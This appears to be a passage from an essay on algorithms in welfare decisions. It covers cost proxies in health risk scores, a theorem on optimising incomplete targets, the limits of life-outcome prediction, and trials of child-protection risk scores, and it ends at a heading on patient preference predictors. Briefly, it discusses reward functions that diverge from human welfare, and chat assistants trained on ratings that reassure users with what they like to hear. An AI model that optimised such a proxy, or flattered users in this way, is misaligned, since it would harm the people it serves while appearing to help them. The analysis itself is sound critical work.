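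The theorem does not support this conclusion. It rules out a single checker that works for every program, but proving that a particular program stops is often easy. A standard neural network, for example, stops after a fixed number of calculations on each input. If a program's search has no fixed end, its designers can set a time limit and decide what happens when time runs out. Passamonti's drone is dangerous because its designers let the strike proceed in that event, when they could have made the drone turn back. A hospital system could call a doctor. Passamonti concedes that not all of the drone's decisions would be incomputable. In any case, a program that always reaches a decision may still decide badly, as one that recommends treatment for every patient would.

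Passamonti's contrast with human beings is even weaker. He writes that a human operator would always decide on something, but he gives no argument for this, and people do freeze or put off decisions until it is too late. Seo and Thorson assume that human moral reasoning is itself a kind of computation. If so, Turing's theorem gives no reason to treat people differently from machines. Even if not, Passamonti still has to explain what lets people always decide, and the halting problem doesn't explain it. Human institutions deal with indecision much as an engineer would, by setting deadlines and deciding in advance what happens if they are missed.

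Passamonti makes a better point that does not depend on Turing. Nobody can predict from what a trained system has learned how it will behave in a situation unlike any it has seen. A time limit does not solve this, because the system may answer promptly and be wrong, like the pupil who writes 1,004.

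## Can welfare be turned into a number for a system to predict or maximise?

Training a model doesn't require a stated rule, but it does require a recorded answer for each past case, called the target or label. Labelling a photograph of a cat is easy, but hospital and council files don't record how well someone's life went. The developer therefore has to use something the files do record, such as a bill or a readmission, as a proxy.

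A system that chooses actions also needs a target, in the form of a reward function that scores outcomes for the system to maximise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) defines an AI as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. By that standard, nearly every system that works from a proxy is misaligned to some degree. The practical questions are how large the difference is and whom it harms.

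### Cost as a proxy for need

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used. That product alone scores 70 million patients a year, according to slides from SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*.

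Researchers can rarely examine how commercial software works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this system's inputs, scores and target. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not race, to calculate each patient's risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

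At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated removing this gap at the cut-off by replacing healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

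The developers had trained the software to predict a patient's total medical cost in the following year, and it did so about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, care for Black patients cost an average of $35,541 that year, and care for White patients cost $34,059. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, though more emergency care and dialysis.

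Everyone in the sample had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some patients still went without care because they lacked transport, could not leave work or children, or distrusted doctors, and that some doctors treated Black patients differently. Whatever the reason, patients who received less care had smaller bills and lower scores, so the data made those who couldn't get to a clinic look much like those who didn't need one.

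Cost was a defensible choice of label because insurers record it precisely, sick people cost more on average, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. To find out how much the choice mattered, the team trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
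|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differ modestly on the usual measures of accuracy, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily have missed this difference. The doctors' review did little to correct the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3 per cent that picking patients at random within each score band would have produced.

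The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to use a better label in a later version of the product. The reduction was calculated from stored records, so it does not show that any patient received better care.

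A count of illnesses is a closer measure of need than a medical bill, but it is still a proxy. Two diabetics can have the same count even if one lives with a daughter who cooks for her and the other lives alone.

### Maximising an incomplete target

The hospital's software only ranked people. A system that keeps acting to raise the number it targets could do more damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about how much.

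In the model, the world is described by L attributes, all of which some person values. Her utility U, a number for how good things are for her, rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. The system maximises a target that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L.

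Their example is a website that recommends content, but the same formulas can describe an invented care home. Suppose a resident's welfare is the sum of her safety, health, company and freedom to come and go. None of the four can be negative, and because staff time is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The home keeps records of falls and illnesses, so its system maximises safety plus health.

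| Stage | Safety | Health | Company | Freedom | Target | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The home is dangerous at the start, so the system initially improves the resident's welfare. After the midpoint, she loses more welfare from having less company and freedom than she gains from better safety and health. The target keeps rising, so a manager who watched only the target would think that things were still improving. Her welfare falls by 1.86 points while the target rises by its last 0.14 points.

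Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. As long as the resident has any company left, the system can reduce it further to gain a little more safety.

Their main theorem concerns how far welfare can fall. It assumes that, for any level of welfare, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads somewhere impossible or bad, as tends to happen with diminishing returns. Under this assumption, for any level of welfare, however low, maximising the incomplete target will eventually push welfare to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes are omitted and whatever optimisation method is used.

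These assumptions can fail in several ways. An omitted attribute often cannot fall very far. The resident's welfare stops falling at 14.14 because nothing in the example can go below zero, and a law that guaranteed her visits and outings would stop the decline sooner. The theorem also concerns a system that pursues its target to the limit. A hospital that scores patients once a year and offers some of them a nurse is far from that limit, and in the example moderate pursuit of the target raised welfare by four points. Goods also don't always compete. A woman whose hip stops hurting may go out more and see more people, although in the model such joint gains run out once the home has used all its resources.

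The model also represents welfare as a single number, U. Anyone who agrees with Tasioulas that some goods have no common scale will doubt that such a number exists. Incomplete targets would be no safer if it didn't, since a life with no company can be worse than one with some, even if nobody can measure the difference.

Finally, the theorem assumes that nobody ever changes the target, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what happens without that assumption. At regular intervals, a person looks at the current state and gives the system a new target, made up of the attributes that now yield the most welfare for the resources they use. They measure this by

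(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which in the care home is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for safety and health and about 0.07 for company and freedom, so the system has the right target. In the "later" row the figures are the other way round, and the manager should have switched the target at the midpoint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a target chosen in this way raises welfare, but only for small changes, and only if the system puts everything it takes from the omitted attributes to use. If it may waste resources, the safest course in the worst case is to turn it off at once.

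They also consider a system that holds every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on a suitable target is a gain in welfare. But the system would need a way to avoid affecting things nobody has listed. Changing the target regularly seems more practical, but it depends on someone who can tell what matters most to this resident now, which is much of the judgement the number was meant to replace.

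### The level of risk and the benefit of acting

Even an accurate prediction of the right outcome may be the wrong basis for a decision. The health systems in the Obermeyer study wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. A risk score estimates

E[Y | X]

the average outcome Y among people with the recorded features X. To decide whom to help, one needs

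E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

where Y(1) is the outcome if the person gets the help and Y(0) is the outcome if not.

Take two invented patients, and let Y be 1 if the patient has an emergency admission within a year and 0 otherwise.

| Patient | Risk without a nurse | Risk with a nurse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Lane, who has advanced heart failure | 80% | 78% | −2 points |
| Mr Reid, who muddles his insulin doses | 40% | 15% | −25 points |

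Mrs Lane ranks first if patients are ordered by risk, and Mr Reid ranks first if they are ordered by benefit. If the programme has one place, giving it to Mrs Lane prevents 0.02 admissions on average, and giving it to Mr Reid prevents 0.25. Mrs Lane might still have a good claim to the place, perhaps because a nurse would ease her last months, but a label that counts admissions would not measure that either.

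Past records can make the problem worse. Suppose nine in ten patients like Mr Reid already had a nurse. Then only 17.5 per cent of them went into hospital (0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 40). A model that learned from those records without allowing for the nurses would score him as low-risk. If a hospital took away his nurse because of that score, his risk would rise to 40 per cent.

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without help over the same year, so no dataset can label each person with the benefit. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, begin with the health-cost software and argue for causal models, which represent how some variables would change if someone intervened on others. They warn that many causal models can fit the same data. A modeller needs experiments, expert knowledge and openly stated assumptions to choose between them. A randomised trial can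 estimate the average benefit for patients like Mr Reid, but the more closely those patients must resemble him, the fewer of them the trial will contain. Child protection agencies face the same problem when they use software that predicts foster-care placement, because a child's chance of being placed doesn't measure how much placement would help her.

### How far individual lives can be predicted

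Both of these formulas give averages for people who share the same recorded features, and an individual may be far from the average. The Fragile Families Challenge, whose organisers published the results in 2020, tested how large this gap is, using a long-running survey of thousands of American families with children born around 2000. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams predicted six outcomes, and the organisers checked the predictions against data they had withheld.

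One outcome was a child's school grades at 15. As Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, report, the teams had 12,942 features from birth to age nine, and the grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The organisers scored predictions by

R² = 1 − (the model's squared error) / (the squared error from guessing the average for everyone)

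so that 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The best model for grades scored 0.19, which means that its typical error was about 90 per cent as large as the guess's, since √0.81 = 0.9. The teams did poorly on the other five outcomes as well. Comparing R² across outcomes is difficult, however, partly because some outcomes were much rarer than others. In the training data, 21 per cent of cases involved a layoff but only 6 per cent an eviction.

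To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. They divide the expected squared error of a model f into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first part is irreducible error, the variation among people whose records are identical. No model that uses the same records can remove it. The second part is learning error, the distance between the model's predictions and the true averages.

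The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error. Some events happened after the age-nine survey. A girl the study calls Bella lost her father, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent the relevant term in the basement playing video games, and his grades averaged 1.75 on a four-point scale, although the model had predicted 3.15. The survey could have recorded other facts, but nobody had asked about them. While Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and Lola's grades were much better than predicted. Hennessey answered a question about how close she felt to her mother, but the lowest available answer, "not very close", didn't capture the physical fights between them.

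Data on more children reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding features can reduce irreducible error, but the model then has more to learn from the same number of children. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 features and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would still have 500,500 weights to estimate.

Lundberg and colleagues studied only one outcome, and they speculate that most life outcomes are hard to predict. They expect exceptions when the period is very short or when an earlier measurement of the same outcome is a good guide to the later one. Some evidence suggests that richer data can also help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that predictions from essays came close to or beat those from genetic data or expert assessment. The sample was people born in Britain in 1958, so the result may not apply to children now. Essays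 might well reveal things that a questionnaire misses, such as Lola's neighbour, but they could not have revealed that Bella's father would die.

This seriously limits software for deciding where a child should live, since such decisions require predictions years ahead. It matters less for predicting whether CPR will restart a heart. But judges cannot foresee a father's death either, and the division of error applies to human predictions as much as to a model's. Low predictability is therefore a poor argument for preferring judges to software, and a better one for arrangements that a court can change when circumstances change.

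### Preferences as the target

A developer might try to give people what they want instead of predicting how their lives will go. Evidence of what people want is plentiful, because they reveal it every time they choose, click or rate something. Tasioulas takes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an example of this approach. He reads Russell's book *Human Compatible* as assuming that the right act is whichever one most fulfils human preferences.

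Tasioulas objects that preferences may rest on prejudice, false information or oppression. He also objects to adding them up, because feeding a few Christians to the lions would maximise the fulfilment of preferences if there were enough bloodthirsty Roman spectators. The second objection is a good one against maximising across a population, but it doesn't apply to a system that judges one patient's welfare by that patient's own preferences.

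His other objection does apply. People reflect on what they ought to want, and a theory that treats preferences as the final measure of value can't account for this. A woman who asks a friend whether she should go back to her husband is trying to work out what to want, so telling her which option she currently prefers won't help.

Tasioulas adds that governments and economists often replace preferences with wealth, which is easier to measure, and then neglect things that markets provide badly, such as access to justice and health care. The health-cost software used a similar substitution, which led to similar neglect of patients who had trouble getting care.

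Counting only informed preferences deals well with false beliefs but less well with oppression, because someone who has learned to expect little may know all the facts and still want little. One could ask instead what she would want if she had grown up with better choices, but deciding which choices are better already requires some view of what is good for people. Software also has no records of informed preferences to learn from. The closest substitute a company could record is what people think of a decision once they know how it turned out.

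Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose using evidence of this kind. (They are a different group from the Andersons who built the health care programs.) Training chat assistants on people's ratings works for code, because a rater can quickly see whether the code runs, but they argue that for personal advice it rewards whatever people like to hear.

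Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, so it rates well every time. Over several weeks, though, such answers can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation, and rating each answer separately won't reveal that.

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that is trained and tested for long-term well-being. To measure well-being, they suggest asking willing users days or weeks later about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. For whole studies, they recommend existing questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people to judge their lives overall, and the PERMA Profiler, which covers several components of flourishing, including relationships and accomplishment.

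They describe three training signals, from cheapest to most expensive. The first is a score for each answer, based on features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user to live with uncertainty or see another person's side. The second comes from a separate model trained to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out for the user, so that training need not wait for the outcome. The third comes from comparing whole conversations by their results and favouring those that led to less regret.

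Anderson and colleagues have proposed such a system but not trained one. They concede that follow-ups can be sparse, biased and intrusive, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. That is a fair case for trying something else, but it doesn't show that the new measures are good. Someone may regret a decision less because of good luck unrelated to the assistant. To isolate the assistant's effect, a company would have to estimate Y(1) − Y(0), for instance by randomly assigning volunteers to different modes. Life satisfaction can also rise because people have lowered their expectations, which brings back the problem of adaptation. And an assistant that minimised regret might talk people out of every risky choice, including those that would have gone well.

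Anderson and colleagues would guard against this by training for several goals at once, including truthfulness, support and the user's agency, with firm limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. The target would then leave out less. But they want the weight on each goal to shift with the context and with the role the user has chosen for the assistant, such as a coach who challenges her or a concierge who does as she asks, and they give no method for setting those weights. To guard against paternalism, they would let the user overrule the assistant or switch modes at any time. That would protect someone asking for advice about her job, but it would not have protected David James, who by the end could not have told anyone that the system had the wrong target.

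## What have risk scores done in child protection?

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes. The formulas usually did as well as the clinicians or better. William Grove and colleagues later pooled more than a hundred such comparisons and reached much the same conclusion. One likely reason is that a formula always weighs a fact in the same way, which a tired expert may not do. But Meehl described a case in which an expert should overrule the formula. A formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he nearly always does, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home.

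Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, describe how child protection agencies moved from unaided judgement to team decisions, and then to checklists that add and subtract points for a caseworker's answers. In the last decade some agencies have begun to use scores that a computer calculates from records they already hold. In Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Draft Ethical Report* (2020), an ethics reviewer for one such project urged officials to look for ways to combine clinical judgement with statistics, and not to idolise either.

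### How a child-protection score works

American agencies receive about four million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). Staff often have only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to the family. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at Auckland University of Technology have built risk scores for this decision in several American counties. The table compares two of them, using *Better Together?* and a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

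| | Larimer County, Colorado | Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Records used to build it | About 500,000 child-referrals, 2010–2014 | Nearly 77,000 referrals, 2010–2014 |
| Features available | Several hundred | 800 |
| Outcome predicted | Removal to foster care within two years | The same, in current versions |
| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Who sees the score | The team deciding whether to investigate | The call screener and supervisor |
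| Automatic default | None | Investigate at the highest scores, dismiss at many low ones |

A referral is a report to the agency about a family. To build the Larimer score, the developers took old referrals and collected the data the agency's computers held on each household at the time, mainly its earlier dealings with child protection. They left out race, ethnicity and disability. They labelled each child by whether they entered foster care within the next two years, then fitted a risk formula of the kind set out earlier, with an added penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They divided the predictions into twenty bands, from 1 (least likely to enter care) to 20 (most likely).

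The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a score ranks people. If someone picks at random one child who went into care and one who didn't, the Larimer model gives the first child the higher predicted risk about 76 per cent of the time. Random guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time. The 1-to-20 scale is easy to misread because a high score can still mean that removal is unlikely. The chance of removal is below 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at 15 and 48 per cent at 20. The computer display included these percentages, but the Larimer teams seem to have discussed only the score.

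The developers chose to predict removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own files. Allegheny's first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that target because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal has a related weakness, since it depends partly on decisions by caseworkers and judges. To check the Larimer scores, Grimon and Mills compared them with hospital records the developers had not used. Children with higher scores later had more admissions of the kinds researchers associate with maltreatment.

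The Larimer score doesn't take into account the allegation that prompted the call, which can be as decisive as the professor's broken leg. A child with no history may have a low score even if a teacher has just reported clear signs of sexual abuse, in which case state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history may have a high score when the caller describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

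Before 2016, Allegheny County's screeners sent investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk families and only three-quarters of the highest-risk ones, according to the county's Department of Human Services. The department offers this as evidence that the screeners made poor decisions, but it measures risk by the score, and the screeners had information about the current allegation.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

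Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills ran a trial in Larimer County with 4,681 children, who appeared on 2,832 referrals. A team of about five social workers reviewed each report and then checked for a score. The computer showed the score only for a randomly chosen set of households, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Managers encouraged the teams to use the score but did not require it. The teams' notes show that they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

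Access to the score did not change the overall rate of investigation, which was about 30 per cent, but children in the group with scores later had 21 per cent fewer injury admissions, or about three fewer for every 100 children. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 29 per cent. The p-value for the current figure is 0.068, so if the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100. This is slightly above the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is 5 in 100.

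Grimon and Mills's main measure is a harm index, which averages six kinds of hospital visit, including emergencies, injuries and exposure to drugs or alcohol. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who went into foster care during the trial than for the other children. They had registered the six components in advance but not the method of combining them, which weakens the result a little, although other methods gave broadly similar results.

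The teams seem to have chosen better which families to visit when they had the scores. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, those in the group with scores later suffered less harm. The agency had not intervened with these children, so the difference points to the teams' choices, though it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6 per cent in the group without.

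The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since they investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. Some of those children already had open cases or had recently had a visit, so another visit might have done little for them despite their high risk. The notes suggest that the teams with scores talked somewhat more about siblings, custody and what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills think that the score spared the teams from having to piece together a family's history and let them consider the new allegation in light of it. They can't rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any number reminded people to think about the family's past.

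### Workers against the score alone

Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the score would do better than the score alone. State law doesn't let a score decide who gets an investigation, so they could not test this directly and estimated it from the control group. They ranked those children by score and supposed that the agency had investigated the top 30 per cent, the same share that workers investigated. Each child then falls into one row of this table.

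| Workers' actual decision | Decision by score alone | Harm assigned under the score-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | The harm on record |
| Leave alone | Leave alone | The harm on record |
| Investigate | Leave alone | The harm on record, assuming that no visit would have been no worse |
| Leave alone | Investigate | The harm on record minus an assumed benefit |

For the last row they use

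max(y − R, H)

where y is the child's recorded harm, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation and H is the lowest possible harm, meaning no hospital visits of the relevant kinds. If a child whom the workers left alone had a harm index of 0.8, and an investigation would have prevented 0.5, the score-only figure is 0.3. Nobody knows the true value of R, so Grimon and Mills tried a wide range.

The third row favors the score, since some of the visits that the rule would cancel presumably did some good. Workers with the score still did better than the score-only rule for any R below one standard deviation, which is about twice the gap in harm between children in foster care and the rest. For larger values, the two did about equally well. But Grimon and Mills describe the difference as "statistically indistinguishable" from zero, so it is a reasonable guess that workers would outperform the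 score, but the trial did not establish it.

The score is also a weak point of comparison, because it leaves out the allegation. FREOPP, an American think tank that favours such tools, notes that many others use details from the call. A score that includes them might do better on its own.

Grimon and Mills also asked whether the agency should have required workers to investigate the highest-scoring children. When teams could not see the score, the children they did not investigate who would have scored 20 later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so requiring an investigation might have helped. When teams could see the score, harm among such children was only 0.1 standard deviations above average. Teams still did not investigate many children who scored 20, but they had become better at choosing which ones to leave out.

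### Results from other counties

A second trial, described in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), had different results. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to a risk score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

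High-scoring children got more intervention in Northampton, but in Larimer they got no more investigations than before. This may be because the decisions differed. Larimer teams were deciding whether anyone should visit a family, and the agency often already knew the families with high scores.

The two trials also measured success differently. Grimon and Mills found no detectable effect on repeat reports, the outcome that improved in Northampton, and they argue that such reports are a noisy measure of harm. In their data, repeat reports from police fell by 12.5 per cent and those from education professionals rose by 7.6 per cent, though chance could explain either change. Reports also depend on who sees the child. A child who moves to a foster home has new neighbours and perhaps a new school, so fewer reports could mean that the child is safer or that different people are watching.

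More foster care placements can't confirm that a risk score was right. If a score predicts placement and supervisors respond to high scores by arranging it, the score helps cause the outcome it predicts. Allegheny County guards against this by hiding the score from everyone who handles a case after the decision to investigate.

Other studies found smaller effects. In Douglas County, Colorado, a trial by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and Grimon and Mills consider it too small to detect effects on children. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large western county whose software, by accident, could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, morning teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals and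 sent some families to a less intrusive assessment. They treated higher-risk referrals no differently, and the effects faded over time.

Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children*, studied more than a million investigations in 121 counties. After counties adopted predictive tools, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children and more often among poor and high-risk children. Haim and Vaithianathan read the study as finding no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments. Counties mostly used these tools after deciding to investigate, so the results don't contradict the Larimer trial, but they are a reason not to expect its benefits everywhere.

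### Race and poverty

Grimon and Mills have weaker evidence on inequality. In the control group, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children had higher harm indexes than other children. Access to the score appears to have cut these gaps by 50 to 80 per cent, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant joint result, which they later traced to an error in how a statistical command handled their variables. They also ran a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every change from a 200 per cent fall to a 200 per cent rise as equally likely. On that assumption, the data mostly rule out a widening of the gaps by ethnicity, sex and income. They urge more caution about race, because only 170 of the children were Black.

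The results on who gets investigated are stronger but come from the same few children. In the control group, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than another child with a similar score. When teams could see the score, the rates were about the same. Grimon and Mills estimate that using the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers investigated without it.

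Allegheny County offers a larger sample, since more than half of its referrals involve a Black child. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares referrals before and after the county introduced its tool in August 2016. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to send an investigator for a Black child than for a White child. That gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterwards. The gap in removals within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or 48 per cent. The county's Department of Human Services had earlier publicised a figure from a draft of the same study, a 73 per cent fall in the removal gap among investigated referrals.

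In a comparison over time, some other change can look like an effect of the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues could partly guard against this for removals, because Pennsylvania requires the county to investigate certain allegations of abuse whatever the score. They could check whether the racial gap had also narrowed among those cases. Both methods gave similar results. The effects were largest at high scores, for which the county's software selects an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it, so this default may matter as much as the score itself.

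NCCPR (2019), an American group that campaigns against needless investigations and removals, accepts that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations but objects to how it did so. An agency can narrow the gap by investigating fewer Black families or more White ones, and a critic of investigations will welcome only the first. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply, in effect, that errors in both directions became less common for both races. But they identify errors by whether children were later removed, so this answer will satisfy only people who think the removals were justified.

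### When workers disagree with the score

During the first year of Allegheny's tool, a software fault caused the system to miscalculate some inputs and show screeners some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores and compared both sets with the screeners' decisions. According to the county's summary, the decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the scores the screeners had seen.

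This is good evidence that the screeners didn't simply follow the tool. They had read the allegation and could look up much of the family's history. But if they could get so close to the right score without seeing it, they may have learned little new from it in those cases. The same researchers also found that decisions in general moved closer to the predicted risk after the tool came into use, so it probably had some influence.

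For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed video recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, in which teams discussed 207 referrals, sometimes with access to a risk score. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they said the software relied too much on history and lacked context. A high score led them to change a decision in only two cases.

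That could still be consistent with fewer injuries in Larimer, because the recordings come from soon after the tool arrived, and a score can have an effect without anyone openly changing their mind. If Grimon and Mills are right, the score mainly directed attention, and a team that asked an extra question about a new boyfriend because of a score would not necessarily say so.

### Objections from families and critics

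NCCPR's main complaint is that these tools produce enormous numbers of false alarms. The developers' own figures partly support this: in Larimer, more than half of the children with the highest possible score did not go into foster care within two years. Defenders can answer that the score only helps to decide whether someone should visit, and that a visit needs much less justification than a removal. But Grimon and Mills accept that investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, and a parent may reasonably fear losing a child as soon as an investigator arrives.

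Critics also object to the variables the models use. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* describes a score that New York City built from cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. Its 279 variables include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood, whether a parent was abused as a child, and earlier contact with the city's child protection agency, even when investigators found nothing. The agency replies that its software only helps staff choose which cases to review. That limits the damage a bad score can do, but it doesn't explain why a parent's childhood abuse should make the agency more likely to look at the family. The best available answer is that such facts predict harm, but better prediction wouldn't settle whether it is fair to use them.

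In 2022, researchers held seven discussion groups about the Allegheny tool with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. According to a summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, participants feared more surveillance and more racism, wanted a greater say in how agencies use such tools, and thought the money would do more good if it went to families. The county responds that nobody had shown participants the evidence on racial gaps, and that some of their complaints were about child protection in general. Its point about race is fair, but it does not address the request for a say or the suggestion about money.

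Another objection concerns who does the research. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article from a campaigning organisation, complains of a conflict of interest around two academics who built most of the field. Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein helped develop the Allegheny tool and, with a third researcher, wrote the study of its effect on racial gaps. Vaithianathan also co-wrote the morning-and-afternoon study. Chouldechova has published with both of them. Grimon and Mills did not build the Larimer tool, but its developers supplied the scores and the random assignments, and the trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. None of the people who analysed the Douglas County recordings helped develop the tool there.

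The overlap is a good reason to want outsiders to replicate the results, but not all of the results are positive. Vaithianathan's own study with Haim found small effects that faded. Grimon and Mills registered their trial in advance, and in the latest version of their paper they withdraw a favourable claim about inequality.

The same article reports that the federal government invited bids this year for up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 to test predictive tools in child welfare. It also lists failures elsewhere, including software in Illinois that assigned more than 4,100 children a probability of death or serious injury of 90 per cent or higher, yet missed children who did die. Its author is plainly hostile to these tools, but if the account is accurate, we can learn little from the Larimer results about what a badly made score would do.

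### Removal and the child's interests

Having fewer injuries is good for a child on any of the three accounts of welfare, so the Larimer trial is modest evidence that a score can help workers protect children. But a hospital record leaves out most of what a family court has to consider. It can show that a boy broke his arm, but not that he misses his sister, or that he has started to sleep through the night since an aunt moved in. Nor does it show what harm a visit did to a family in which the investigator found nothing wrong. No study has measured how well these scores assess the factors on the Children Act checklist, and the developers didn't design them for that. A score helps workers decide whether to investigate, but the caseworker and the court still have to judge what would be best for the child.

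A predicted chance of removal doesn't show whether removal would be best for a child, even though a judge orders it only after considering the child's safety and well-being. A model trained on removals predicts which children the system tends to remove, including any it should have left at home. Researchers who test the model against later removals can't detect those mistakes, because each one counts as a correct prediction. To find them, researchers would have to compare how children fared in care with how similar children fared at home, and preferably ask the children.

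Davene Roseborough, whom Defector interviewed, was in foster care in New York from age eight to eighteen. During those years she lived in a series of homes, some with locks on the refrigerator, and suffered physical and sexual abuse. If a tool like Allegheny's had given her a score of 20 when she was seven, the developers would have recorded that score as a success because she later entered foster care.

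## Can software predict what an incapacitated patient would have chosen?

A preference predictor estimates what a patient would have chosen, so it is at least meant to reflect the patient's point of view, unlike a child-protection score, which predicts what officials will do. Doctors ask relatives for a substituted judgement, meaning their view of what the patient would have chosen. The predictor would assist or replace those relatives, and its supporters usually start from evidence that relatives often misjudge the patient's choice.

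### How often relatives are right

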